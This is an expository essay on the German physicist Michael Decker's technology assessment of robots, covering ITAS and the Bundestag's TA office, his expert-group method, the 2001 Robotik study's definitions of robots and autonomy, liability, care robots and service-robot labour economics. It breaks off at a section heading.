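# Michael Decker's technology assessment of robots and autonomous systems

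## Technology assessment, ITAS and Decker's career

Michael Decker is a German physicist who works in technology assessment (TA), research that examines the likely consequences of a technology and the alternatives to it, to advise policymakers, developers and the public. Since June 2025 he has been director general of the Deutsches Museum in Munich and a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Before that he spent 22 years in Karlsruhe, first at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) and then as a senior manager of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), to which ITAS belongs.

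Throughout his work on robots, from 1997 onwards, Decker asks when a robot can take over what a person does and when it should. Engineers can answer only the first part. For the second, economists have to judge whether the robot is worth its price, lawyers have to settle who pays for the damage it causes, and philosophers have to ask whether there are jobs, such as nursing or bringing up children, that people would rather keep for people. Much of Decker's writing is therefore about methods for getting these specialists to produce a single piece of advice.

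### What technology assessment is for

DRZE's *Technology assessment*, an introduction by a German ethics centre, dates the field to the 1960s and 1970s, when general optimism about progress began to fade in the US and Europe. Its first users were legislators. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by an act of 1972. Decker (2023) writes in *Emerging and enabling technologies. A challenge for technology assessment* that Congress did so because it wanted better control over the executive, kept receiving studies that contradicted each other, and lacked information relevant to its decisions. Decker's own method is largely an attempt to deal with such contradictory studies.

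Ideally, technology assessment (TA) gives the customer a set of conditional statements of the form "if we take this measure today, we will reach these goals, as far as anyone knows, and these are the uncertainties". It does not give the customer a decision. In his habilitation text (the second thesis that traditionally qualifies a German academic for a professorship), *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Decker (2007) insists that TA contributes knowledge towards solving social problems with technology but has neither the means nor the legitimacy to solve them itself.

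A complete analysis takes years, but a parliament has to vote before the next election, so somebody must choose which facts to look at. Decker calls these choices relevance decisions. His example in the 2023 lecture is the Covid pandemic, when Germany severely restricted schooling while Switzerland accepted more infections and kept teaching. Both governments had to act on what they judged relevant at the time, and new findings sometimes became policy the next day.

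### ITAS and the Bundestag

Germany was slow to copy the American model. According to ITAS's chronology, the first parliamentary initiative came in 1973, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, got its own office 17 years and two study commissions later. According to EPTA, the network of European parliamentary TA bodies, the Bundestag signed a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre on 29 August 1990, after a tender, for a three-year pilot. This created the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). The Karlsruhe department that ran it became ITAS on 1 July 1995, the year the American OTA closed.

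ITAS has operated TAB ever since. In June 2023 the responsible Bundestag committee voted unanimously to extend the arrangement to August 2028. *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years* (2023), a KIT announcement reprinted by India Education Diary, describes how studies are chosen. Specialist committees and parliamentary groups propose topics, and the Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment chooses among them. The parliamentary groups must reach consensus both to commission a study and to accept the finished report. This makes it hard for a majority to order a study for use against the opposition, though presumably it also keeps some divisive topics off the list. TAB has about ten researchers and a budget of 2.6 million euros a year, which also pays for its partners and outside experts.

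TAB is only one part of ITAS. The institute also advises federal and regional ministries and coordinates a group of eight European institutions that advises the European Parliament. ITAS does its own research too, on subjects such as nuclear waste, energy and mobility. Its teams mix philosophers, engineers, sociologists, economists and natural scientists.

### Two kinds of robot

The method that Decker applied to robots came from the Europäische Akademie in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, an institute that studies the consequences of science and technology, and not from ITAS. Decker and Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, set it out in a 2001 chapter, "Rational Technology Assessment as Interdisciplinary Research". Decker (2010), in *Interdisziplinäre Zusammenarbeit in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, gives the fullest step-by-step account, using the academy's robotics project as a worked example.

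A project starts by analysing the situation: what the technology is, whether politicians are already arguing about it, what the public thinks of it, and how far it has developed. For robots in the mid-1990s, this took little time. There was no political debate. The arguments of the 1970s and 1980s about how industrial robots affected jobs and safety at work were dying down, and the public had a mostly friendly picture of robots from science fiction, though Decker notes some disappointment that real ones could do so little.

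In describing the state of development, Decker distinguished industrial robots from service robots, and the rest of his work relies on this distinction. An industrial robot works among people who know the machine. A service robot works partly or fully autonomously outside industrial manufacturing, for people or for equipment, and may encounter what Decker calls uninvolved third parties, such as travellers in a railway station or visitors in a hospital. He cares more about this contact than about how intelligent the machine is. He classes an autonomous vehicle in a closed hall as a mobile industrial robot. Such machines were already on the market, while robots that would meet bystanders were still laboratory prototypes.

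The distinction is sensible because a factory can train its workers and fence off the machine, while a hospital visitor has had no training and never agreed to deal with a robot. In 2011 Decker and Dillmann started from the same contrast between industrial robots, which were established in nearly every branch of manufacturing, and robots entering people's everyday lives, which raised the open questions.

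### Choosing the experts

Once the question is clear, the project leader has to decide who should discuss it. Robotics, economics, law and ethics are obvious choices, but each contains specialities that also matter, and the list soon gets too long. Decker thinks ten people is nearly the upper limit for a serious discussion. But leaving out a relevant discipline weakens both the analysis and its credibility with the people meant to act on it.

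His solution is to rank the disciplines by relevance and involve them to different degrees. In the robotics project, artificial intelligence and liability law were fully represented. A specialist in comparative law wrote a supplementary study and attended the few meetings that dealt with it. Links between machines and the human nervous system, a promising route to better prostheses, were covered only in individual sessions because the group wanted to look at robotics in general.

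Each full member usually represents a whole discipline alone, and so must be able to present fairly schools of thought other than their own. Decker concludes that established scholars suit the job better than young ones, who still have to make their names by defending a position. He adds in a footnote that well-known scholars also bring a study more attention and legitimacy.

### Seed texts

The group then writes. The habilitation text lists "seed texts" (*Saattexte*) and joint authorship first among the instruments of interdisciplinary research. These are drafts from the single disciplines, which the group discusses and the authors revise until together they support a set of recommendations. In the order of the 2010 account, it goes like this:

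1. Each member sets out how the question looks from his or her own discipline. The group uses these first statements to correct its work programme and then fixes it.
2. The members agree on terms. "Robot" itself needed a definition, since an automatic garage door also has a sensor, a controller and a motor. "Autonomy" was worse, because engineers apply the word to machines and philosophers and lawyers apply it to persons.
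3. They question each other's drafts. The lawyer, for instance, wants to know whether the law should treat an autonomous robot as a thing, an animal, a person or an agent acting on someone's behalf. To get an answer, the lawyer must first explain what separates these categories, and the engineer must then describe the robot in terms of those features and not in the usual engineering ones. Both have to rewrite.
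4. The group drafts recommendations and puts its arguments in order. An ethical premise may lead to a technical requirement, which has legal consequences, which cost money. Each author now revises again, so that the text takes up the argument before it and prepares the one after it.
5. The recommendations come out short and addressed to someone in particular. The disciplinary texts behind them must still satisfy specialists, and must contain enough cross-references for a reader to follow the whole chain.

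Outside experts from the same disciplines meet in one room to review the work at three points: near the start, when the first ideas for recommendations exist, and at the end. Decker argues that sending each chapter to a separate reviewer would not work, because a good answer from the engineer depends on a good question from the lawyer, and a reviewer who sees only one of the two cannot tell what went wrong. Where a discipline has rival camps, the project leader should also invite the opposing camp. Nobody expects the camps to agree, but the other disciplines can see how much depends on the dispute. The leader then has to adopt each criticism or give reasons for rejecting it.

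This is a reasonable answer to the trouble Congress had with its contradictory studies, because the experts argue before the advice goes out and politicians do not have to judge between them. It is less clear that the resulting advice is better. Decker defends the procedure by explaining how it works and does not compare it with others, and he concedes that the effect of such research outside science is hard to prove.

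### Who speaks for the people affected?

Nobody in such a group is there as a patient, a nurse or a window cleaner. This matters because "should a robot do this?" is a question about values, not a purely technical one. Efremenko (2022) makes the objection more generally in *Technology Assessment*, arguing that normative evaluation "cannot be a task for experts only" and needs a broader group of social actors. Many TA institutions work that way. In consensus conferences, for example, citizens and interest groups negotiate a position, and scientists provide information.

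Decker does not dispute the description, and writes that a purely scientific group completely lacks participatory elements. Defending such groups in his own name in 2007 and 2010, he argues that TA only advises, so the experts are not deciding for anyone. In his view, scientists should also make recommendations on a contested subject only after trying to agree among themselves, since this gives the recommendations the most legitimacy that science can supply by itself. He adds that experts who have already been through such a discussion are more useful to citizens, who otherwise have to sit through quarrels between disciplines. He would put the expert group before a participatory process or inside it, and suggests comparing the recommendations from each, but he leaves open how to join the two.

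The first part is weaker than it looks. Advice from ten eminent professors carries weight, and the footnote about famous names shows that Decker wants it to. The point about sparing citizens the disciplinary quarrels seems right, but it applies only to the middle of a project. Values come in earlier, when someone decides what the problem is and which disciplines are relevant. Decker and Grunwald warned in 2001 that even very good work can hardly make up for a mistake at this stage. Grunwald had argued a year earlier that those affected, or citizens generally, ought to take part at this point, and Decker reports his view without contesting it. In the robotics project, the academy and its experts made these choices without those affected or other citizens. The group later recommended that patients be able to veto the use of robots with decision-making scope in their treatment, so it took patients'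 interests seriously, but it worked out for itself what those interests were.

Decker's later position is closer to that of the critics. In his 2023 Vienna lecture he said that formally correct democratic procedures are sometimes not enough to legitimise a decision about technology, and he named the participation of stakeholders and citizens as a major motivation for TA.

### From Heidelberg to Munich

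Decker studied physics in Heidelberg, with a minor in business and economics, and took his doctorate there in 1995. TUM's *Prof. Dr. Michael Decker* lists a postdoctoral stay at the German Aerospace Centre before he changed fields. In the preface to his habilitation text, he writes that he came to TA only at the Europäische Akademie, and he credits Grunwald's writings with drawing his interest to the field. Grunwald was the academy's deputy director from 1996 until he left to head ITAS on 1 October 1999.

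Decker led three projects at the academy, including the robotics study of 2001. That study predates his time at ITAS, which he joined in 2003. His habilitation, which he completed at Freiburg in 2006 under Grunwald's supervision, is still based on the three academy projects.

Biographies differ on Decker's role at ITAS. TUM's describes him as head of the institute until 2015, and Deutsche Telekom's *Professor Michael Decker* describes him as its director before his next post. Notices from the time are more precise. According to ITAS's *Professor Michael Decker appointed as collegial head of institute* (2015), he became deputy head in 2004 and received a university chair in technology assessment at KIT in 2009. He later became second head alongside Grunwald, who had previously led the institute alone and had started the process himself. ITAS announced the appointment on 22 June 2015, retroactively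 from October 2014. On 1 October 2015, Decker left to lead KIT's Division II, which covers informatics, economics and society. According to a notice in ITAS's journal (December 2015), his work at ITAS was suspended for his term there, and Grunwald was again in sole charge.

Decker was therefore Grunwald's deputy for about ten years and his equal for one. The institute's chronology lists Decker as becoming director of TAB in January 2004, but this is probably a mistake for his appointment as deputy head of ITAS, since Grunwald had taken over TAB in 2002 and still led it in 2023.

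Heading the division was a much larger job. KIT's *Michael Decker New General Director of the Deutsche Museum* (2025) puts the division at 110 professors and around 1,200 employees, with responsibility for two research programmes of the Helmholtz Association, a large German federation of research centres. He held the post for almost ten years. The records of his appointments do not show him setting ITAS's research agenda in that period, so the institute's research should not be treated as his. He did stay connected to ITAS, whose name appears on the Vienna lecture of 2023.

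KIT's short biography (*Kurzlebenslauf*) also lists him as head of the federal research ministry's advisory board on innovation and technology analysis and of a board on public dialogue about technology at the VDI, the association of German engineers. He was spokesperson of the Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung (NTA), the network of TA researchers in the German-speaking countries. In these positions he could push for TA questions in the ministry's analysis of new technology, raise them with engineers, and represent his field in public. The posts were advisory, however, and KIT does not credit him with any particular programme or decision when listing them.

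On 1 June 2025 Decker became head of the Deutsches Museum, which has roughly 550 staff, and took up a TUM chair in science communication and technology assessment. He explained the move by saying that the museum shows technologies and also discusses their good and bad consequences for society, as he had done at KIT.

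## Replaceability and the 2001 study of robotics

In 1997 Decker published a working paper whose title translates as "Perspectives on robotics. Reflections on the replaceability of human beings". It was part of the preliminary study for the Europäische Akademie's robotics project. For that study, he had to break a very broad topic into questions that single disciplines could answer. Decker credits Carl Friedrich Gethmann, the academy's director, with the idea of asking about replaceability.

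In 2000 he returned to the question in an English-language book chapter, which opens in an imaginary hospital. A robot five feet tall greets visitors at the main entrance, looks at them through two digital cameras and leads them to emergency admission, a patient or the administration. Other robots serve meals and feed patients, and wheelchairs drive themselves to the examination rooms. Physicians use a software system to evaluate their diagnoses. In the operating room, a robot bores holes, cuts tissue and sews up the wound while the surgeon sits in a chair with a joystick. Robots in intensive care record blood pressure, pulse and oxygen levels and can suggest further treatment.

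Some of these robots replace the person who used to do the job, such as the porter at the entrance. With others, the person still does the job, as when a surgeon operates with a joystick. Decker assesses one action at a time, whereas a single verdict on robots in hospitals would ignore this difference.

### A robot as a means to an end

Decker assumes that people build robots to reach goals. If engineers fail to build a robot for some job, the goal stays the same and people pursue it in another way. A robot is therefore one means among several, and it makes sense to judge it against the others, above all against the person who does the job now. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether robots can replace human beings as such. Decker adds that roboticists usually want to replace only part of what a person can do.

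This keeps much science fiction out of the discussion. Its weak point is the assumption that the goal stays the same. Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner may start picking cables up off the floor to clear its way, or come to expect a clean floor every day. A hospital with a feeding machine might gradually come to think of feeding as only getting food into patients. The machine and the nurse would then no longer serve the same goal, and comparing them would be much harder.

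### Four tests

The comparison has technical, economic, legal and ethical parts. The 2007 habilitation text describes them in detail but presents them as the questions of the preliminary study, so they probably go back to 1997.

For the technical test, Decker imagines a buyer with a list of requirements for a vacuuming robot. Above all, the robot must be able to vacuum. It should also finish the living room in a given time, cover the whole floor, recharge itself, break nothing and not be too loud. The buyer compares it, at least indirectly, with pushing a vacuum cleaner by hand.

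His economic example is window cleaning, where the question is how large an area of glass must be before a robot costs less than a human cleaner. The robot never falls ill and needs no breaks, but it is expensive to buy and needs maintenance. The calculation should also include any work it leaves undone. What happens to the economy if robots replace all window cleaners at once is a separate question, which cannot be answered from a single firm's accounts.

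The legal test concerns who is responsible when a robot bumps into something or someone. This is harder to decide for a robot that learns, because once it has left the factory, its developer does not know what it has learned and can no longer predict particular actions. It is then unclear whether a buyer who is not an expert on robots should be responsible for those actions, and whether bystanders must be able to tell what the robot will do next.

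The ethical test concerns whether there are jobs that people do not want to hand over at all, and what reasons they can give. The academy wanted reasons that others could follow, whatever their own morals. It considered whether one can reasonably expect a person or group to accept a technology in the general interest, and a survey showing that people accept it was not enough. Decker also points out that a service includes friendliness, communication and understanding as well as function, safety and reliability.

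Decker describes the ethical test as a way to identify where robots should not be used, but it can also support replacing people with robots. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, give the example of camel racing in the United Arab Emirates and other countries, where robots replaced child jockeys and a United Nations committee on children's rights welcomed the change.

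Of the four tests, the technical and economic ones compare the robot with a person and can narrowly favor either one. The legal test mostly leads to conditions on the robot's use. The ethical test can rule the robot out, however cheap and capable it is. Decker gives no formula for weighing the results and leaves that to discussion in the expert group.

In *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern?*, a talk in Vienna, Decker (2017) described three relations alongside the tests. A robot can supplement a human action, replace it or surpass it. The surgeon's joystick robot supplements a human action, the robot at the entrance replaces one, and a robot that drills more precisely than any hand would surpass one. It is unclear when he first used this list. The group was at least close to the idea of surpassing in 2001, because its first recommendation was to promote "expansion robots", presumably machines that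 let people do what they otherwise could not.

Decker (2022) still used all four tests in *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a talk to safety specialists in Wuppertal, and still illustrated the first two with vacuuming and window cleaning. For the legal test, he had added the example of software that analyses X-ray images. He illustrated the recommendation on expansion robots with machines including RI-MAN, a Japanese care robot, and put a question mark after its name.

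### The study and its authors

The robotics project led to a 280-page book, *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and colleagues, 2001). The academy's scientific advisory board had to accept the report before it counted as one of the academy's own studies.

Decker and his seven co-authors covered the disciplines that the tests require. Thomas Christaller worked on artificial intelligence, and Gerd Hirzinger and Gerhard Schweitzer worked on robotics. Joachim-Michael Gilsbach was a neurosurgeon, Dieter Sturma was a philosopher, and Karl Lauterbach, later federal health minister, was a health economist. Erich Schweighofer specialised in legal informatics and in international and European law, and later sat on Austria's robotics council, the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz.

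The book opens with an introduction and a chapter on the academy's method, then covers the technology, human action, the law and health economics, and ends with 16 recommendations. The test cases come from medicine, which Decker explains offered interesting robots, close human relationships such as those between doctor and patient, and hospital visitors who might run into the machines. Medicine also has an unusual economy, in which the state regulates heavily and the market does not decide everything.

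### What counts as a robot

The group defined robots as sensorimotor machines that extend people's capacity to act. In the wording Decker still quoted in 2017, they consist of mechatronic components (mechanics combined with electronics), sensors and computer-based control. They are also clearly more complex than other machines, because they have more degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a larger and more varied range of behaviour.

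An automatic door, the group's own problem case, meets most of the definition and helps anyone whose hands are full. Only the clause about complexity excludes it, since all it can do is open and close. The same clause excludes a washing machine, even one that weighs the laundry and adjusts the water, because its drum turns on one axis and it otherwise follows a short list of programmes.

A car is harder to classify. An ordinary car has many sensors and computers and extends what a person can do, but the driver makes nearly all the decisions. Automatic braking, lane keeping and parking each add to what the car does on its own, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes a robot. The definition was probably good enough for eight people to agree on their subject, but a law would need a threshold.

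Pure software falls outside the definition because it has no moving parts. The wheelchair in the imaginary hospital may be a robot, but the program that checks diagnoses is not, even though a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a wheelchair collision.

The group's definition of robots as extending human action is compatible with its question about replacement, because a robot can extend what some people can do while replacing others. A robot at the hospital entrance extends what the hospital's management can do and replaces the porter.

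Nagenborg and colleagues adopted the definition in their survey of European rules for robots, which was part of the EU project ETHICBOTS. They kept the part about extending human action and shortened the clause about degrees of freedom to the word "complex".

### Three levels of autonomy

To settle what "autonomy" should mean, the group distinguished three levels, which Decker still quoted in 2017.

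Technical autonomy is complex automation designed to leave the machine some freedom to control itself and act within a certain space. Personal autonomy, which the authors consider autonomy proper, is a person's ability to form attitudes and act spontaneously, in ways nobody can predict even in principle. Persons act for reasons, which need not be moral or even particularly sensible. A typical case is a life plan, which involves wishes about what to wish for. Ideal autonomy would belong to persons who acted only as morality requires. Its models are Rousseau's social contract and Kant's kingdom of ends, so no actual person meets this standard.

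Machines reach only technical autonomy because the other two levels require a person who acts for reasons. Being unpredictable would not give a robot a higher level of autonomy. The developer of a learning robot cannot predict its behavior because he lacks information, whereas the authors hold that no amount of information would make a person predictable.

This is a philosophical position on persons more than a finding about machines. Anyone who believes that human behaviour is predictable in principle will not accept the boundary, and the scheme offers no test for whether a future machine acts for reasons. The scheme is still useful in practice because calling a robot autonomous in the engineer's sense does not make it responsible for anything, so lawyers have to hold a human being or a company responsible.

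### Recommendation 2

The recommendation Decker has quoted most often concerns the position of humans in the control hierarchy. It begins with the principle that people set the ends, which follows from treating robots as means. The authors connect this principle with a ban on instrumentalising people, which designers have to respect when they settle who or what makes decisions.

People can take responsibility for how robots work only if they can control them, which requires the robots to be transparent, predictable and open to influence. The authors therefore attach great importance to the human-machine interface and to the program that controls the robot. Learning robots make such control difficult, since they are useful partly because nobody has fixed their behaviour in advance.

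Finally, wherever a robot can make some decisions itself, the people affected must be told and must consent, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care in particular, a refusal should count as a veto.

Outside medicine and care, this protection is rather weak. A hospital could argue that visitors who walk past a sign about robots have tacitly consented. The patient's veto is much stronger. The academy usually asks what people can reasonably be expected to accept, but under the veto a patient may refuse a robot that every expert finds acceptable.

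Critics have objected that the veto presumes the patient is mentally fit to use it. Many of the intended users of care robots have dementia. Someone else would have to refuse on their behalf, and relatives or a nursing home may have their own reasons for wanting the robot. The veto is also worth little to a patient whose only alternative to the robot is a long wait for a nurse.

### Who pays for the damage

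On liability, the group stayed close to existing law. The robot's keeper is liable only if he or his assistants are at fault, for instance through poor organisation, operation or maintenance. The manufacturer is liable for faults in production, design and instructions under the usual product liability. But an injured bystander can hardly prove what went wrong inside a machine he cannot see into. The group therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the keeper shares responsibility for the robot's opacity. It also asked courts to make claims easier within existing law and suggested an insurance scheme modelled on ordinary liability insurance.

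Nagenborg and colleagues adopted the reversed burden of proof for robots that learn. A keeper could avoid liability by showing, for example, that he had followed the manufacturer's instructions, in which case the manufacturer would be liable. They also proposed putting a "black box" in each robot, which a body set up by the industry could examine after an accident.

They were less happy with the study's doubts about using the liability of animal keepers as a model. They replied that national rules on dogs had become much more detailed, and that under German law a keeper who fails to supervise a dog can be liable for a road accident the dog caused only indirectly, by irritating other road users. The comparison seems good for learning robots, since a dog also does things its keeper never taught it.

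The 2001 group had also criticised existing worker-protection rules for trying to keep people away from the robot, which is impossible in some jobs. Nagenborg and colleagues took up this criticism and asked whether the EU's machinery rules suited teams of people and machines.

### Care, and the problem of single actions

In *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (2008), Decker applies the scheme to the care of elderly and infirm people. He cites an estimate by a German welfare organisation that the country lacked 40,000 caregivers, and one by the World Health Organization that the world was short of more than four million doctors, nurses, midwives and other health workers. His ethical standard is Kant's formula of humanity, which requires us always to treat people as ends. In a footnote he quotes it as forbidding us to treat anyone as a means, but Kant wrote "merely as a means". The missing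 word matters in care because every patient uses the nurse as a means of getting washed, which wrongs nobody as long as the patient still treats the nurse as a person.

The 2001 study had already recommended that only humans should provide care responsibly to other humans. It argued that anyone who replaces a patient's caregivers with robots treats the patient as an object. The study accepted robots as tools and assistants, such as computer-aided ventilators, aids for moving a patient to another bed, and robots that help old and disabled people to live independently.

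The recommendation contrasts care by people with care by robots that have replaced them, but the staff shortage complicates this contrast. Where nobody applies for the job, the alternative to a robot may be less care or none. Nagenborg and colleagues were also wary of replacing nurses. They thought that care by machines might need special justification, because a nurse can be one of the last people an old or ill person still talks to. The means-to-an-end argument is useful here too. If the robot is only one means of getting people cared for, the assessor also has to consider the others, including better pay for nurses.

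A more basic objection is to dividing care into separate actions. A nurse who feeds a patient also notices that he is having trouble swallowing, asks about his daughter and sees that he is sadder than yesterday. If three robots passed every test for feeding, measuring blood pressure and bringing drinks respectively, the ward could sensibly approve each replacement, and the patient could still go all day without anyone talking to him.

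Decker's early texts contain part of an answer. He counted friendliness and understanding as part of a service, so an assessor can add them to the list, and the recommendation on care keeps human caregivers present. But even a longer list does not show what is lost when one person no longer does all these things together.

By 2012 Decker had changed the unit of assessment to the whole context of action, and he wanted to improve the situation overall. He cited *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“* (Krings, Böhle and colleagues 2012), a short study he had written with colleagues at ITAS. Lifting and bending show why the whole context matters. They are particularly hard on caregivers and contribute to decisions to leave the profession, so a machine that takes over this work might keep nurses on the ward. It might equally give management a reason to employ fewer of them, and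 a test of how well the machine lifts would not show which effect it would have.

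## Service robots and human labour, 2009 to 2017

A service robot, such as one that lifts patients, has to work in a place that nobody designed for robots. A car maker can rebuild a production line around its robots because a factory hall is a closed space, but a hospital cannot move its corridors, and few families will rearrange a flat to suit a robot. Service robots also work around untrained bystanders, who had concerned Decker since the 1990s.

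In *Service robotics* (2011), Decker, Dillmann and colleagues based their plan for a new joint assessment on these two differences. All seven authors worked at KIT, and they included a roboticist, an economist, a philosopher, two lawyers and a specialist in work science, which studies how jobs are organised and how they affect people. By their count, manufacturers had sold 77,000 professional service robots worldwide by the end of 2010. About 30% were for defence, rescue and security and 25% for agriculture. In these areas experts could supervise the robots or keep other people away, and most of the harder uses were still to come.

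### Farms, roads and homes

The group compared three settings. On a farm, a milking robot works in a cowshed that the farmer can adapt to it, although the cows remain unpredictable. The farmer can train the staff thoroughly and even make them pass an examination. But the machines have no safety cages, and a customer or a cyclist on a farm track may run into a machine.

Driver assistance systems, which keep a safe distance or brake for the driver, work on public roads among pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers have licences and insurance, but since nearly everyone should be able to drive, a manufacturer can't expect them to become experts on robots. The benefits could be large. A Bosch study of rear-end collisions with injuries found that half of the drivers had braked too gently and 30% had not braked at all.

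Robots face the greatest demands in private homes. A child or a sick person may be unable to read the manual, arrange maintenance or judge what the machine can do, so the robot has to do most of the adapting. The group's examples ranged from Pleo, a toy dinosaur that acts hungry or tired, to ARMAR, a humanoid robot that fetches drinks from the fridge and loads the dishwasher.

### What each discipline asks

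The group wanted every discipline to look at the same user or worker, but with different questions:

- Engineers ask how a robot can learn its task and its surroundings from someone who cannot program.
- Economists ask who has a reason to build or buy the robot, and whether those who pay for it, including any changes to the building, also get the revenue. They have to count the jobs that robots create as well as those they replace.
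- Lawyers ask how the state should regulate a machine whose uses nobody can foresee, and who pays for damage. Very strict liability could stop development, while very lax liability could let enough faulty robots onto the market to put people off.
- Psychologists ask which tasks people should keep, when a robot may act without an order, and whether it may correct a human mistake.
- Philosophers ask what would count as successfully supporting, replacing or surpassing a human action.

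The philosophers added that a robot can only act "as if" it filled a human role. It can do what a nurse does, but we call the robot caring or understanding only as a metaphor. This affects the assessment, because anyone who counts friendliness as part of good care must first define friendliness in a machine. But the philosophers' point is about the meaning of words and doesn't settle whether patients mind. A patient might know that the robot's sympathy is an imitation and still feel better for it.

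### The results of 2012

The next year the group published its first papers by discipline, written in the style of the seed texts. The editorial *Service robots on their way?* (Decker and Henckel, 2012) explains how the papers fit together. Decker reviewed earlier technology assessments, ethical writing and user trials, and drew from them a set of criteria for judging service robots.

Several of these criteria concern the robot's appearance. The robot should look friendly, safe and suited to its task, and it should be as small as the work allows. A high-tech look raises expectations that the robot may not meet. Most people in the studies preferred robots that did not look human, but residents and staff surveyed at one old people's home wanted a silver humanoid about 1.30 metres tall. Decker concludes that the right appearance depends on the use.

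A robot's behaviour should also suit its task. In one experiment, a robot with either a funny or a serious manner encouraged people to exercise. People liked the funny robot more but did their exercises better with the serious one. A developer who only asked people which robot they liked would have chosen the less effective one.

The studies largely agreed that a robot must adapt, first to a new user and later to changes in that user. To do so, it has to observe people, often with cameras in their homes, so Decker asks for rules on who may see the data, as well as clear rules on responsibility. *Legal aspects of service robotics* (Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, 2012), by the group's lawyers, covers liability and administrative control. According to Decker and Henckel, the lawyers concluded that negligence cannot be defined until operators have basic safety rules to follow.

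Developers should also find out early what users want and test each version with them. But it is not always obvious who the user is. In the old people's home, the residents prioritised help with their health, such as contacting the doctor, remembering medication and getting out of a chair. The staff prioritised help with their work, such as taking residents to meals and reminding them to drink. A home that buys a single robot may have to choose between the two groups.

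These criteria are a good guide to whether people will accept a robot, but a weaker one to whether it will still be useful after a year, because many of the trials were short and no robot was present during the survey in the old people's home. None of the trials measured employment. Decker ended by saying that the labour market and changes in work processes still needed study.

In *Service robotics*, Ott (2012), the group's economist, thought that service robots would probably create more jobs than they destroyed and would replace only low-skilled workers, as the milking robot does. Surgical robots, by contrast, assist highly skilled people. She reasoned from these examples, without employment data, and warned that the effects would differ greatly between uses.

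### The cheapest degree of automation

In *Service Robotics and Human Labor* (2017), Decker, Fischer and Ott returned to the question of jobs with an economic argument and one from work science. The economic argument begins with a simple case in which robots and people are perfect substitutes, meaning either can do any part of the job equally well. A firm then only has to choose what share of the work to automate, from 0% to 100%. As this share rises, the firm spends less on labour and more on robots, and it picks the share with the lowest total cost.

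A window-cleaning firm might start by automating the large, flat panes, where a robot saves a lot of labour. Corners and skylights come later and need more expensive equipment. The firm should stop when automating a little more would cost as much as it saves. According to a footnote in the paper, this is usually not the point at which the firm spends equal amounts on robots and labour. If robots become cheaper or wages rise, the best share of work to automate goes up.

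Decker and his co-authors conclude that the cheapest solution divides the work between robots and people. This holds only if each further step of automation costs more or saves less than the one before. If one cost rose and the other fell at constant rates, the firm would normally automate everything or nothing. The condition is plausible for window cleaning, but they do not show that it holds for services in general.

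Perfect substitution also leaves out a robot that helps a worker do more. For this the authors use a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from given inputs:

Y = A·H^α·[a(bR^θ + (1−b)L^θ)^(ρ/θ) + (1−a)M^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

The symbols mean the following:

- Y is total output.
- H, M and L are the amounts of high-, medium- and low-skilled labour, and R is the amount of robots.
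- A is general productivity, which raises output from all inputs equally.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of high-skilled labour.
- a and b are also weights. b divides the inner bracket between robots and low-skilled labour, and a divides the outer one between that pair and medium-skilled labour.
- θ sets how easily robots and low-skilled workers can replace each other, and ρ does the same for medium-skilled workers and the pair. Both can be at most 1. Values from 0 to 1 describe substitutes and negative values describe complements.

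Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1−θ) for robots and low-skilled labour. It is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of robots to workers rises when robots become 1% cheaper relative to wages.

The effect of cheaper robots depends heavily on this elasticity, as an example that is not from the paper shows. Suppose robots become 10% cheaper and wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2 (θ = 0.5), firms use about 23% more robots per low-skilled worker, since (1/0.9)² is about 1.23. With an elasticity of 0.5 (θ = −1), they use only about 5% more. Spending on robots relative to low-skilled wages rises in the first case and falls in the second. The example doesn't show how many workers lose their jobs, because firms with lower costs may also sell more and hire.

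Decker and colleagues estimate none of these values from data. The form of their equation also builds in the result that highly skilled workers gain when robots raise output. High-skilled labour stands outside the square brackets, so on the usual assumption that workers earn what they add to output, it always receives the same share of income, α. They chose this form in line with an old hypothesis in economics, that machines complement skilled workers more than unskilled ones, so the equation can't serve as evidence for that hypothesis.

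They also expect robots to replace people early in a technology's development and to complement them as it advances. They give no evidence for this order, and their own account of robots moving from routine tasks to non-routine and mental ones could equally support the reverse.

### Which tasks should people keep?

The work-science argument draws on Fischer (2012), in *Interdisciplinary technology assessment of service robots*. He recalls an early industrial robot that could insert screws but not tighten them. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to a worker, who had to tighten screws all day.

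Contrastive task analysis is meant to produce robots that complement workers instead of copying as much of them as possible. The designer starts by comparing what people and machines each do well. Robots are good at precise work that varies within limits. A simpler machine is enough for a task that never varies, and a dishwasher washes dishes better than a robot with arms. Robots soon fail at tasks that vary without limit, such as looking after small children. Strenuous jobs, night work and tasks that an old or ill person can no longer manage alone fall between these extremes.

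Decker and colleagues want service staff to keep control of decisions because of what they call the automation paradox. While everything works, the staff do mental work that is tiring but undemanding. When something goes wrong, they suddenly have to make a difficult decision that they may have forgotten how to make. Formal authority over the final decision would not be enough, because a nurse who approves the robot's suggestion a hundred times a day gets little practice in judging for herself. She would need to make some of the decisions herself from the start.

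Fischer also wanted people to be able to stop or overrule the robot at any time, for two reasons. The first was that a robot could distinguish a drink from a detergent but could not think that it might poison someone. This reason is now weaker, since current language models can easily describe that danger. The second was that hardly any service workplace is standardised enough for a developer to guarantee safe behaviour in advance, which is still true.

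Work science also undermines the assumption that robots are perfect substitutes for workers. Customers cannot tell from a finished car whether a person or a robot welded it, but in a service they pay for the work itself, and they may disagree about whether sympathy is part of it. If they do, it is unclear whether the robot and the worker provide the same service, and comparing their costs does little to show which to use.

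### Who comes under pressure

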